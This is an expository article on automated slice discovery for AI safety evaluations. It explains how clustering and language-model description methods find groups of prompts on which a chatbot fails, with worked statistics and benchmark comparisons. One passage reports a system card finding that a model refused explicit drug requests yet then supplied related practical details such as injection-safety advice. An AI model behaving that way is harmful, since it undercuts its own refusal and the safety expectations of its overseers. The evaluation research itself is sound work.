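# Automated slice discovery and intersectional failure search in AI safety evaluations

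## Slices, failure rates and what an average hides

A slice is a subset of test examples that share a property, such as all the prompts in Swahili. Slice discovery is the search for slices on which a machine-learning model fails unusually often, and a slice discovery method proposes such slices without being given a list to check. These methods are needed because a model with a good overall score can still fail often on some slices. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) cites classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays partly by looking for a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. These classifiers often make mistakes on patients without a drain, for whom a missed collapse can be fatal.

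Language models have weak slices too. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that identifies toxic comments poorly when they are about one demographic group. In a safety evaluation, the failures are harmful answers, and the weak slice may be one kind of request.

### From prompts to a score

In most safety tests of chatbots, testers collect prompts that ask for something harmful, the model answers each one, a judge labels each answer safe or unsafe, and the testers divide the number of unsafe answers by the total. The judge is usually a language model, called an LLM judge, because people cannot read every answer. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a large test of this type from the industry consortium MLCommons. Its official set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories, and several language models act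 together as the judge. The test converts the percentage of unsafe answers into a grade from Poor to Excellent, mostly by comparison with a reference system. The system gets a grade for each hazard and an overall grade, which MLCommons intends for people making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy the system.

The model's answers also vary from one try to the next. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, score each answer as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and give each prompt its own probability of failure. They ran 5,694 prompts through a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, five times each, and 7.50% of the answers were unsafe. A separate run with 150 answers per prompt gave nearly the same rate, 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554. The shorter run had missed about half of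 the prompts that could fail. A prompt that fails 2% of the time, for example, has a 90% chance of producing no failures in five tries.

An average can also measure two different things. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Slice discovery concerns the wider universe. A cluster of failures matters because new requests of the same kind will probably fail too.

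### One bad cell among 180

A hypothetical test covers 10 languages and 18 harm categories. Each pairing of a language with a harm category is a cell, meaning a slice defined by one value from each of two or more attributes. The test has 180 cells with 50 prompts each, or 9,000 prompts in all. The model fails on 2.8% of the prompts in 179 of the cells and on 40% in the remaining one, say Swahili requests about weapons.

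The overall failure rate is the average of the cells' failure rates, weighted by each cell's share of the prompts. Here it is (179 × 2.8% + 40%) / 180, or 3.0%. If the developer brought the bad cell down to the 2.8% rate of the others, the average would fall by only 0.21 percentage points. That is less than the average's sampling error, which is about ±0.35 points at 95% confidence with 9,000 prompts. Even if the bad cell failed on every prompt, it would raise the average only 0.54 points above 2.8%.

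| Group | Prompts (support) | Failure rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 9,000 | 3.0% | |
| All Swahili prompts | 900 | 4.9% | 2.1 points |
| All weapons prompts | 500 | 6.5% | 3.7 points |
| Swahili and weapons | 50 | 40.0% | 37.2 points |

Support is the number of test examples in a slice. The gap is the failure rate inside the slice minus the rate outside it, in percentage points; some papers call it lift. The weakness here exists only in the cell that combines Swahili and weapons. Breakdowns by language or by harm show it faintly, and a reader who saw only those two lines would guess at a mild weakness in Swahili and another in weapons. Nearly all of the cell's excess is an interaction, the part of a cell's failure rate that the separate effects of its attributes do not predict.

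Published averages could hide cells like this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It gives an overall harmless-response rate of 94.67%, plus or minus 0.73 points, for the model without a system prompt. If all 112 pairings of area and language occurred equally often, one that failed 40 points more often than the rest would lower the overall rate by 0.36 points, about half the stated margin. Anthropic does report some results by policy area. The new model scored almost two points below its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, and most of that difference came from requests about illegal substances. There are also separate rates for child safety (99.90%) and for suicide and self-harm (99.30%), but each of these pools all seven languages.

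Safety scores can vary widely between domains. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average of 73.2% safe answers over 10 domains, with a standard deviation of 26 points. Twelve of the 20 models had a perfect score in at least one domain.

### The problem stated formally

A slice discovery method starts from a set of examples, an outcome for each, and sometimes a record of their attributes. In a safety test the outcome is 1 if the judge calls the answer unsafe and 0 if not. The method returns a set of membership functions ψ₁, …, ψₖ. Each takes an example and gives 1 if the example belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. A group qualifies when

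failure rate where ψ = 1  >  overall failure rate + ε

and the auditor chooses the margin ε. This is close to the version in Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*. Eyuboglu and colleagues compare the slice with the examples outside it instead, and for their trained models they set the margin at ten points of accuracy.

A slice's failure rate can be compared with the overall rate or with the rate on the remaining examples, and the choice matters for large slices. If a slice holds a share s of the examples, its excess over the overall rate equals (1 − s) times its gap from the remaining examples. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, audited a model on 160 questions that required it to look up codes in linked tables. The model failed 65% of the questions with a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others, a gap of 57.5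 points. Half of the questions had long chains, so the excess over the overall rate was half the gap, or 28.75 points. For a slice that is one cell in 180, the two measures hardly differ.

The group "every prompt on which the model failed" satisfies the inequality for any margin because its failure rate is 100%, but nobody can learn anything from it. Both formulations therefore also require coherence, the degree to which one human-understandable description fits the examples in a slice.

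Support, gap and coherence trade off against one another. In the table above, widening the slice from the cell to all Swahili prompts multiplies the support by 18 but shrinks the gap from 37 points to 2. Narrowing a slice makes it easier to mistake chance failures for a high failure rate. A cell of five prompts with a true failure rate of 3% has a 14% chance of showing at least one failure, and one failure in five gives a measured rate of 20%. Among 180 such cells, about 25 would show a rate of at least 20%, even though the true rate is 3% in all of them. Support outside the slice also matters. Repantis and colleagues dropped one property from a test of 150 questions because only nine questions lacked it.

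Yu and colleagues write the conflict into a single objective. They link each example to its nearest neighbours among the other examples, then look for the group that maximises

total loss in the group + λ × number of links inside it

with a cap on the group's size. Loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. A small λ lets the method gather scattered failures, and a large λ makes it prefer examples that resemble each other even if the model handles some of them well. No value is right in general. The authors themselves put coherence first once performance in the slice is low enough, since a person has to interpret the result.

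How fine a slice should be also depends partly on its purpose. In a photo collection where a model errs on men with blond hair, *CB-SLICE* (2026) argues for separating the young men from those with rosy cheeks, because a broad group can mix several causes of failure and make it less clear how to fix them. That seems sensible for a photo classifier with plenty of data, but a safety tester with 50 prompts in a cell rarely has enough to split it further.

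### What a fixed list leaves out

An auditor could inspect all 180 recorded cells, but they cover only the characteristics someone thought to record. *BehaviorBox* (2025) makes this point about the first slice-finding methods, which relied on metadata and so could find only groups that the metadata already described. *AILuminate* grades by hazard category and says later versions could improve by grouping on several characteristics at once. This would help auditors examine cells, but not properties that have no label.

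Researchers who checked chest X-ray classifiers by sex found performance gaps between men and women that they could not explain. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) instead clustered the images and compared the clusters where the classifiers performed best and worst. For collapsed lungs, chest drains were more common among the men in some groups of images, and when the team balanced the test set for drains, the difference between the sexes was no longer statistically significant. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, they noticed ECG cables, which had not been on any list of attributes to check. Among patients without the disease, 95% of the images they labelled from the worst cluster showed cables, compared with 10% from the best. The labellers were not radiologists, and the link between cables and the sex gap in atelectasis remains a hypothesis, but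 a check by sex alone would not have suggested it.

Something similar happened in Anthropic's tests. In many of the failures on illegal substances, the model refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details in the name of reducing harm. In one case, it declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Grouping results by policy area or prompt language would not isolate this pattern.

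### Real slices and false ones

A search over many groups will turn up some that look bad by luck. In another version of the 180-cell example, five cells are truly weak, and the auditor's rule has a 1% chance of flagging any given sound cell by accident. The audit flags six cells, four of them weak and two sound.

Recall is the share of real high-failure slices that a method finds, here four out of five, or 80%. The other two flagged cells are spurious slices, meaning that their high observed failure rates come from chance or measurement error and do not recur in sound new data. They make up a third of the report, and the false discovery rate is the average of that share over many repetitions of the audit. The family-wise error rate is the probability of reporting at least one false finding across all the tests. If each of the 175 sound cells has a 1% chance of being falsely flagged, and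 false flags are independent, this rate is 1 − 0.99¹⁷⁵, or 83%. A team that can investigate every flagged cell may tolerate a fair number of false ones, but someone about to publish a single accusation against a product should worry about the 83% chance of at least one false finding.

To know that a rule has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the auditor needs a null distribution, the range of results expected if the effect did not exist. Repantis and colleagues approximate one by shuffling the slice labels among the examples, leaving the failures where they are, and recomputing the gap after each shuffle. They also keep a holdout set of examples, which they exclude from the search and use only to check its findings. In their table-lookup audit, the slice with long chains had a gap of 67 points in the half they searched and 48 in the holdout half. The largest gap found in a search tends to shrink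 like this on new examples. With 80 questions in each half, noise also moves the figures, and another slice's gap rose from 27 points to 42.

A holdout set offers little protection against a bad judge. If a judge's errors are concentrated in one language, that language will show a gap in both the search half and the holdout half. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their automated labels with one author's reading of 200 answers. The two agreed on 80% of the answers, and the author agreed with 81% of the judge's failure labels. *AILuminate* names judge error as the largest source of uncertainty in its scores. Its judge errs towards calling safe answers unsafe, because its designers most wanted to avoid missing unsafe ones.

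Nobody has the full list of weak slices for a real model. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) points out that a method's false discovery rate can't be calculated without that list. Recall can't be calculated either. Researchers therefore build test cases with a known weak slice. Domino, which clusters the examples, found the slice in 36% of 1,235 such cases.

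### Three ways to search

Clustering needs no recorded attributes. It turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar inputs lie close together, then groups neighbours and ranks the groups by failure rate. It can find the ECG cables, but it can also return a group that no one can describe.

When attributes are recorded, a method can instead combine them and compare the resulting cells. Each cell is described by its attribute values, but the number of cells grows quickly. Ten attributes with five values each make 1,125 cells of two attributes and 15,000 of three, and most of the three-attribute cells will have few examples or none.

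Both of these sift existing results. The remaining approach uses earlier results to guide new tests, either by writing prompts or by sampling more answers. Broadwater and Broadwater took the prompts with no failure in five tries and ranked them by how likely each seemed to fail later. With 150 answers per prompt from the separate run, 40.8% of the top tenth failed at least once, against 16.0% of all prompts in that pool. The enrichment, which is the failure rate among selected examples divided by the rate in the pool they came from, was about 2.5.

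## Clustering embeddings to find groups with many failures

Olesen and colleagues divide the usual clustering procedure into four steps. First, a neural network turns each input into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers. The embedding can come from a separate model or from the last hidden layer of the model under test, which the model uses to compute its output. Second, some methods compress the embedding to 128 numbers, or even to two, because clusters are easier to find in fewer dimensions. The third step groups inputs whose embeddings are close together, and the fourth ranks the groups by how badly the model under test does on them.

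K-means, the simplest clustering algorithm, places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its points. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Slice discovery methods more often use a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as k overlapping bell-shaped clouds. It adjusts each cloud's position, width and share of the points until the clouds together fit the data well.

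Ranking clusters by failure rate alone tends to favour small ones. A cluster of five prompts with three failures (60%) ranks above a cluster of 50 prompts with 20 failures (40%). PlaneSpot, introduced in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, multiplies the failure rate by the number of failures, which would give the small cluster a score of 1.8 and the large one 8. Olesen and colleagues resample each cluster many times to estimate a range for its average error, then choose the cluster with the highest lower bound.

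Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) introduced an early method of this kind, GEORGE, in *No Subclass Left Behind*. They noticed that unlabelled subclasses often form separate clusters in a network's features. GEORGE finds these clusters and then trains the network to do well on the worst one, which raised accuracy on the worst subclass by up to 22 percentage points over standard training. Later researchers used the clustering stage alone to look for slices where a model performs poorly.

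### How an embedding hides or reveals a failure

Suppose a test has 200 harmful prompts, half in English and half in Swahili. In each language, 50 prompts are about weapons and 50 about drugs. The weapons prompts divide evenly into firearms and explosives, and the drug prompts into stimulants and opioids. The model gives unsafe answers to 20 of the Swahili weapons prompts, ten on firearms and ten on explosives, and to one prompt in each of the other three combinations of language and topic.

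One embedding model places translations close together. It puts weapons and drugs 3 units apart, the two subtopics within each 1 unit apart, and the two languages only 0.1 units apart. K-means with four clusters separates the prompts by subtopic and mixes the languages. The firearms and explosives clusters each have a failure rate of about 20%, so the auditor concludes that the audited model is somewhat weak on weapons in general. Asking for more clusters may not help, because real prompts have many finer topic differences that the algorithm would split on before it splits on language.

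A second embedding model is most sensitive to language. It puts the languages 3 units apart, weapons and drugs 1 unit apart, and the subtopics 0.1 units apart. With these embeddings, the same algorithm now returns the four cells.

The auditor could also keep the first embedding and add the outcome as an extra number, 0 for a safe answer and 2 for an unsafe one. In the best split into four clusters, one cluster then contains all 21 weapons failures and nothing else. Twenty of them are in Swahili, so a reader would notice the language even though the embedding barely encodes it.

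| Embedding | Four clusters | Failure rate of the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Translations close together | Firearms, explosives, stimulants, opioids | 22% (11 of 50) |
| Languages far apart | The four pairings of language and topic | 40% (20 of 50) |
| Translations close together, outcome added | Weapons failures, other weapons prompts, stimulants, opioids | 100% (21 of 21) |

The 100% failure rate is an artefact, because prompts were selected for the cluster partly by outcome. To learn that the model fails on 40% of Swahili weapons prompts, the auditor has to count the safe answers too. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery* describes a similar case, where a classifier correctly classifies 90% of photos of zebras with people. A method that returned only the other 10% would suggest that the classifier always fails on such photos.

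### Searching for one bad region

Plain clustering doesn't use information about failures until the ranking step, so it can split a region where the model performs poorly across several clusters. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) fitted ordinary Gaussian mixtures with 20 or 50 clusters to four datasets and compared the worst cluster with the region their method found. On three datasets, their region had a higher average loss than any cluster. On the fourth, two clusters had a higher loss but covered fewer examples.

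Their method, Spotlight, does not divide up the whole dataset. It places a ball in the embedding space, with a centre μ and a precision τ that sets how narrow the ball is. An example with embedding xᵢ gets the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

which is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge. The method then moves and resizes the ball to maximise the weighted average loss:

Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ,  subject to  Σ kᵢ ≥ S

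Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and S is a minimum size that keeps the ball from shrinking onto the single worst example. The ball starts out covering the whole dataset and gradually shrinks. To find a second region, Spotlight reduces the losses of the examples in the first and searches again.

d'Eon and colleagues tested Spotlight on 20,000 Amazon reviews, using a sentiment classifier trained on English sentences. Spotlight had no language labels, but the first region it found consisted of Spanish reviews, which the classifier consistently rated as negative. Sorting the reviews by loss would not have revealed this, because nearly all the reviews with the highest losses had star ratings that contradicted their text. Plain clustering partly found the problem too, since one of GEORGE's three worst clusters also contained many Spanish reviews.

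The minimum size, S, is a serious limitation for safety tests. The team set it at 2% of the data for images and 5% for everything else, after finding that the smallest regions they tried were too selective to show a common theme. In the 9,000-prompt test with one bad cell, 5% is 450 prompts, nine times the size of the cell. A ball containing all 50 Swahili weapons prompts would also have to include 400 others. If those failed at the usual 2.8%, the average failure rate inside the ball would be only 6.9%. An auditor could set S to 50, but would have to know the size of the weak slice before finding it.

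### Clustering inputs and outcomes together

Adding the outcome to the embedding worked in the small example because the embedding had only three numbers. Eyuboglu and colleagues added the loss to real embeddings, and this often failed to find the weak slices. They think the other dimensions outweighed the loss.

PlaneSpot avoids this by first reducing the classifier's features to two numbers for each example in one class. It adds the classifier's confidence in that class, multiplied by a weight, as a third number, then clusters the triples with a Gaussian mixture.

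Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, keeps up to 256 dimensions, compresses longer embeddings to 128, and changes the mixture model. Each cluster j has its own distribution of embeddings z, of correct labels y and of the model's predictions ŷ. Domino looks for the clusters that maximise this log-likelihood, a measure of how well they account for the data:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

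P(j) is the share of examples in cluster j, and the other factors measure how typical example i is of that cluster. The exponent γ sets the weight of the label and the prediction relative to the embedding. When γ is 0, Domino is an ordinary Gaussian mixture. When γ is large, each cluster tends to contain one kind of mistake, but its inputs may have less in common.

Domino raises the label and prediction factors to the power γ, which the paper sets to 10, so each counts ten times in the logarithm of an example's fit with a cluster. This is less extreme than it looks, because an embedding of 128 numbers contributes 128 terms to the same sum. The paper recommends lowering γ when the groups make no sense to a reader and raising it when the model does well on them. Domino fits 25 clusters, keeps those in which the predictions differ most from the correct labels, and can propose a phrase to describe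 each one.

### Grouping errors by cause

Whether a model's errors have the same cause does not depend only on how similar the inputs are. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces InfEmbed, a method that groups examples a model gets wrong for the same reason. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test example would change if developers retrained the model without one training example. Each test example then has a list of influences, one for every training example, and similar lists suggest a common cause. Because the lists are as long as the training set, InfEmbed compresses each to about 100 numbers before clustering them with K-means.

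For a simple linear classifier, the similarity between two test examples comes down to

(y − p)·(y′ − p′) × x·x′

where x is an example's representation, y its correct label written as a vector, and p the predicted probabilities. The first factor is large when the model makes the same kind of mistake on both examples, and the second when the inputs look alike to the model. These are roughly the ingredients that Domino combines, but InfEmbed has no γ to choose. When the model is confident and right, y − p is close to zero, so such examples have little pull on the clusters.

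On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, one of InfEmbed's groups mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. The training images that most harmed the model's predictions on this group all contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a snake. A method that grouped photos by subject would probably have separated the snakes from the clocks.

Wang and colleagues also tried InfEmbed on a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. It made 475 errors on 7,600 articles. Nine of the 25 clusters contained 452 articles, of which the classifier got only 3% right, so these clusters held more than 90% of the errors. In one of them, the classifier had labelled all 45 business articles as world news, perhaps because they named countries. Another had 139 articles, mostly labelled in the dataset as technology and classified as business, and many of those dataset labels may be wrong.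 As with the weapons failures above, the very low accuracies partly reflect how the clusters were formed, so they do not measure how often the classifier misclassifies business articles that mention a country.

InfEmbed needs the training data and the model's internal gradients. An outside auditor of a commercial chatbot normally has neither.

### Groups that need not be round

Yu and colleagues' method, MCSD, uses an objective that adds up loss and neighbour links. Like Spotlight, it looks for one group at a time. Because only links between neighbours count, the group can be long or curved. MCSD measures a group's coherence by its manifold compactness, which is the number of neighbour links inside the group divided by the number of members. A manifold is a curved surface within the embedding space, and high-dimensional data often lie near one.

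A sensible measure of coherence should rate a narrow group as more coherent than the broad group it belongs to. Variance, a common measure of spread, failed this check on a collection of celebrity photos, where it was higher for men with blond hair (39.6) than for everyone with blond hair (36.2). Narrowing a group by hair colour or sex raised its manifold compactness every time.

### The 2022 benchmark

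Domino's 36% success rate comes from 1,235 classifiers that Eyuboglu and colleagues trained with weak slices planted on purpose. Of these, 984 classified photos, 221 chest X-rays and 30 recordings of brain activity. The team used three kinds of slice:

- In 202 settings the slice was rare. One subclass made up only 1% to 10% of its class in the training data.
- In 706 settings there was a misleading correlation. The team selected the training data so that the target went together with some other attribute, and the classifier could learn the attribute instead.
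- In 327 settings the labels were noisy. The team gave wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of a subclass.

The measure was precision-at-10, the share of planted-slice examples among the ten that a method places most firmly in a group. If the method returns several groups, only the best one counts. Domino's success rate was 12 percentage points higher than earlier methods'. When every method used the same embedding, Domino's clustering step averaged 64% precision on rare and noisy-label slices in photos, about twice the precision of GEORGE, the second-best method.

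A much simpler baseline beat Domino on correlation slices in photos. It sorted the examples by confusion matrix cell, which for a yes-or-no classifier means into correct yeses, incorrect yeses, correct noes and incorrect noes. In the chest-drain case, for example, the classifier's incorrect noes are close to the weak slice. The baseline also did well on correlation slices in the medical data, and these slices make up 57% of the benchmark.

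Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, the Domino team's own summary, says that slice discovery still needs a lot of improvement. Recall was low even though most of the scoring rules were generous. A method could score highly with ten well-chosen examples, no matter how much of the slice it missed. It was not penalized for the other groups it returned, although an auditor without the answers would have to examine all of them. The test was strict in one respect, because a method got no credit for finding any other real weaknesses the trained classifier had besides the planted one.

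### How much the embedding matters

Eyuboglu and colleagues also kept Domino's clustering step fixed and changed the embedding. For the trained photo classifiers, they compared the classifier's own features with those of two outside models, CLIP (trained on pictures paired with text) and BiT (trained on pictures alone). CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own features by nearly 15 points of precision-at-10. The difference was much smaller on correlation slices. A classifier that relies on a misleading attribute has to represent that attribute, so its own features can reveal the slice.

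The best choice of embedding also depends on the data. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery*, Spotlight used the classifier's features and Domino used CLIP. Spotlight found more of the weak slices in computer-drawn shapes, and Domino found more in photos. The researchers attribute part of this to CLIP, whose training images probably resemble photos more than drawings.

### Newer measurements

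Yu and colleagues ran four methods on 886 settings from the public version of the Domino benchmark. These are the average precision-at-10 scores:

| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

Wang and colleagues report that InfEmbed beats Domino in eight of nine combinations of data type and slice type, for instance by 65% to 40% on rare slices in photos. InfEmbed and MCSD can't be ranked from these results, because Domino's scores differ between the two papers, which means the test conditions were not the same.

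Precision-at-10 is a poor measure of how much of a slice a method recovers. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery* measured this more directly, using 100 classifiers trained to detect whether a drawing contains a square. Each classifier had one to three planted weak slices. A slice counted as found only if the method returned groups that each had at least 80% of their images in the slice and together covered at least 80% of it. Recall was 88% for PlaneSpot, 79% for Spotlight and 64% for Domino, and 2% to 9% of the groups they reported were false. On photos, recall fell to 48% for PlaneSpot, 14% for Spotlight and 38% for Domino, even with both thresholds lowered to 50%.

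Even the photo results may overstate how well these methods would work in a safety test. Recall fell as the number of weak slices grew from one to three, and most methods had more trouble with narrow slices than with broad ones. Many misses occurred because a method merged two weak slices into one group. The planted slices in the drawings were also extreme, with accuracy near zero inside them and about 99% elsewhere. A cell where a chatbot fails 40% of the time gives a much weaker signal.

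PlaneSpot came first in that study and last in the comparison by Yu and colleagues. In each study, the researchers' own method came first. Some of the difference may come from settings such as the number of clusters or the minimum size, which affect the results considerably. The PlaneSpot researchers chose their settings using 20 extra test cases with known weak slices, which nobody auditing a real model has.

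Higher recall can also come with more false findings. When Wang and colleagues repeated part of the drawing experiment, InfEmbed found 91% of the slices and PlaneSpot found 85%. But 15% of InfEmbed's groups were false, compared with 7% of PlaneSpot's.

### Results on text

These benchmarks contain images and brain recordings but no text. Yu and colleagues include a text case study of a classifier that detects toxic comments. The classifier caught 61.2% of toxic comments overall, but only 25.2% of those in the group that MCSD picked out. Its accuracy on the groups from the other three methods was between 46% and 56%.

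The study gave ChatGPT ten comments from the group and ten from the toxic comments as a whole, and asked for the main difference. ChatGPT described the first ten as detailed discussions that defended marginalised groups. A check confirmed that most comments in the group were positive about minorities. The study suggests that the classifier treats a supportive tone as a sign that a comment is harmless. This is plausible, but ten comments are weak evidence for it, and a fresh set of toxic comments with a supportive tone would be a better test. The study cannot give a recall figure because the weak slices were not planted.

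*AIA²* (Rao, Han and Huang, 2026) clusters text by both its content and the model's output. It joins an embedding of the text to the model's predicted probabilities, which it multiplies by a weight α. It then links each example to its nearest neighbours and looks for densely connected groups. A language model writes extra training examples for labels that are scarce in a group, and the cycle repeats over several rounds of training.

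The paper sets α to 0.1, which gives the prediction very little weight. Cosine similarity, a common measure of how close two embeddings are, is 1 when they point in the same direction. With this α, completely different predictions separate two texts only as much as a 0.01 drop in their cosine similarity would.

The researchers tested different versions of the method on tweets about five disasters and measured accuracy on the disaster where the trained model did worst. Accuracy was 71.8% with joint clustering by content and predictions, 70.0% with content alone, 65.5% with predictions alone and 70.8% with random groups. Clustering by content alone was therefore no better than chance here. The joint version's 1-point lead over random groups is about the size of the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. These figures measure how useful the groups were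 for repairing a model, not what share of its weak slices the method found.

A separate check compared the groups with attributes that the method had not seen. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match, the groups scored 0.64 against the five disasters, but only 0.27 against the seven sources in a collection of security documents. Clusters with such a low score could easily spread the failures specific to one source across several groups.

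### When the model writes free text

Unlike a classifier's mistakes, which have a correct label and a wrong prediction, a chatbot's answer to a harmful request has only the judge's verdict. An auditor could still use Domino by setting the correct label to "safe" for every prompt and treating the verdict as the prediction. The label factor in the log-likelihood then equals 1 in every cluster and drops out. Domino would cluster the prompts by embedding and verdict, with γ setting the balance between the two, and rank the clusters by failure rate.

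The confusion-matrix baseline isn't useful in this setting because, with one correct label, the matrix has only two cells, safe answers and unsafe answers, and the unsafe cell contains every failure. If the test also includes harmless prompts, on which a refusal is a mistake, the baseline can at least separate unsafe answers from needless refusals.

Spotlight and MCSD need less adapting because they take an embedding and a number for how badly the model did on each example. d'Eon and colleagues used Spotlight on film recommendations and question answering as well as classification. Yu and colleagues used MCSD on a system that locates pedestrians in driving scenes, and it picked out pictures taken at night. For a chatbot, the number could be the judge's verdict or the share of unsafe answers over repeated tries. InfEmbed is harder to adapt because it needs a loss that can be traced back through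 the model, which a separate judge's verdict does not provide. An auditor with full access to the model could measure the loss against a reference refusal, but a safe answer in different words would then count as partly wrong.

The auditor must also decide which text to embed. Embeddings of the prompts will tend to group requests by topic or language. They could miss the pattern in Anthropic's tests on illegal substances, where the model refused the request and then supplied related details anyway, because the similarity between those cases is in the answers. Embeddings of the answers might group those cases together, but they would also separate refusals from compliance, which the judge has already recorded, and many of the clusters could reflect only that difference.

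Using the chatbot's own internal features is also difficult because language models produce a separate representation for each word or piece of a word, with no obvious single one for the whole text. d'Eon and colleagues had this problem with their question-answering model, so they used the representation of a special marker that stands for the whole input. Spotlight then identified the two question topics with the highest loss, but the team found little structure beyond topic.

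## Describing a group in words and checking the description

A clustering method returns a list of examples. Before acting on it, a developer needs to know what the examples have in common and whether the system fails on other examples of the same kind. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, imagine an engineer who is testing object-detection software for a self-driving car and concludes from a cluster of failures that the software misses stop signs in snow. The engineer's company might then collect more pictures in snowy regions or delay its launch there. If the software detects stop signs just as well in snow, the company has wasted the effort, and retraining on the extra pictures could make the software worse elsewhere.

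A description such as "stop signs in snow" is a hypothesis about where the model fails. Johnson and colleagues call it correct if the model's accuracy on the described group is lower than its overall accuracy by more than a chosen margin. The group includes every example that fits the description, even those outside the cluster the description was based on.

### Matching phrases to a cluster's centre

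To describe its clusters, Domino relies on embedding models such as CLIP, which place a picture close to text that describes it. Domino averages the embeddings in a cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and compares the difference with a list of thousands of phrases. It returns the phrase t with the highest value of

z(t) · (z̄(cluster) − z̄(class))

where z(t) is the phrase's embedding and the other two terms are the averages.

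Subtracting the class average removes what the whole class shares. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for how much a photo looks like a bird and one for how much sky it contains, and that a cluster averages (3, 2) while the class of bird photos averages (3, 0.5). Without the subtraction, "bird", at (1, 0), scores 3 and "sky", at (0, 1), scores 2. With it, "bird" scores 0 and "sky" scores 1.5.

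Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the descriptions on photos, using weak slices whose names they knew. Domino ranked the right name or a synonym first for 35% of rare slices, 41% of correlation slices and 39% of slices with noisy labels. The right name was among the top ten for about half of the slices or slightly more.

The procedure always returns a phrase, even when a cluster's members have nothing in common. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, quote two nonsensical descriptions that earlier researchers had reported: "a photo of setup by banana" and "a photo of skiing at sandal". A description can also be too broad. If the list has no phrase that combines the two attributes, the best match for a cluster of Swahili weapons requests may be "Swahili" or "weapons" alone, and either would send the auditor to a much larger group with a much lower failure rate.

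### Asking a language model what to look for

Chen and colleagues call methods like Domino "slice-then-tag" because they form a group first and describe it afterwards. HiBug2 is a "tag-then-slice" method that labels every image with attributes and then forms groups from the labels, so each group has a description from the start.

HiBug2 gets the attributes from a version of GPT that can read images. It prompts the model to describe how pairs of images differ and to name features that could make one category look like another. The attributes cover the main object, the background and the image as a whole, such as its sharpness. For each attribute, the model then drafts a list of possible values, extends the list using some of the data, and assigns a value to every image.

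On photos of five kinds of bear, HiBug2 found that one classifier tended to confuse white teddy bears that were not holding anything with polar bears. Counting only combinations of three attributes with accuracy at least 20 points below average, it reported 1,086 slices for that classifier and 11,357 for a small model that estimates people's poses. That is too many to investigate, but many of them must overlap, and some are probably chance findings, since a slice needs only ten images.

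Changing the attribute values in a description can also suggest new slices. Chen and colleagues replaced one value in a weak slice's description with the most similar alternative, or asked GPT for combinations likely to cause errors. On images that fitted the new descriptions, the models' average performance was between 7.6% and 64.6% lower than usual in all three tasks. This is better evidence than a plausible description, because the descriptions were chosen without using those images.

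HiBug2's language model proposes attributes without access to the classifier's errors, whereas *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) starts from them. For each class, LADDER averages the classifier's internal representations of the images it got right and subtracts the average for those it got wrong. It then searches a collection of captions or medical reports for the 100 or 200 sentences closest to this difference. For X-rays of collapsed lungs, several of the top sentences mentioned chest tubes.

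GPT-4o receives the sentences without the images, proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on, and writes several test sentences for each. For each attribute, LADDER scores every image in the class by its similarity to the test sentences, then compares the classifier's accuracy on images that seem to have the attribute with its accuracy on those that seem to lack it. The classifier detected about 98% of collapsed lungs in X-rays with chest tubes and 31% in those without. The 31% is an estimate for all collapsed lungs without tubes, not just for a cluster of failures, because LADDER also scores the images the classifier got right.

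Free text can express relationships that a list of tags would miss. In one artificial dataset, every image in a class had a yellow box to the left of a red one, and LADDER found that the classifier relied on that arrangement. The method can also use recorded data in place of captions. On mammograms, it found a 19.5-point accuracy gap between patients aged 70 or over and the rest.

LADDER can only find an attribute that someone has written down. It also averages a classifier's errors, so if the classifier fails for two unrelated reasons, the average mixes them, and the retrieved sentences may describe neither well.

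### Reading the description from the model's own concepts

Domino, HiBug2 and LADDER all use an outside model to describe a group, and its description may include something visible in the images that did not cause the errors. *CB-SLICE* avoids this by working with concept bottleneck models, which predict a list of human-readable concepts, such as a bird's size or beak shape, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. An auditor can overwrite a concept and see how the final prediction changes.

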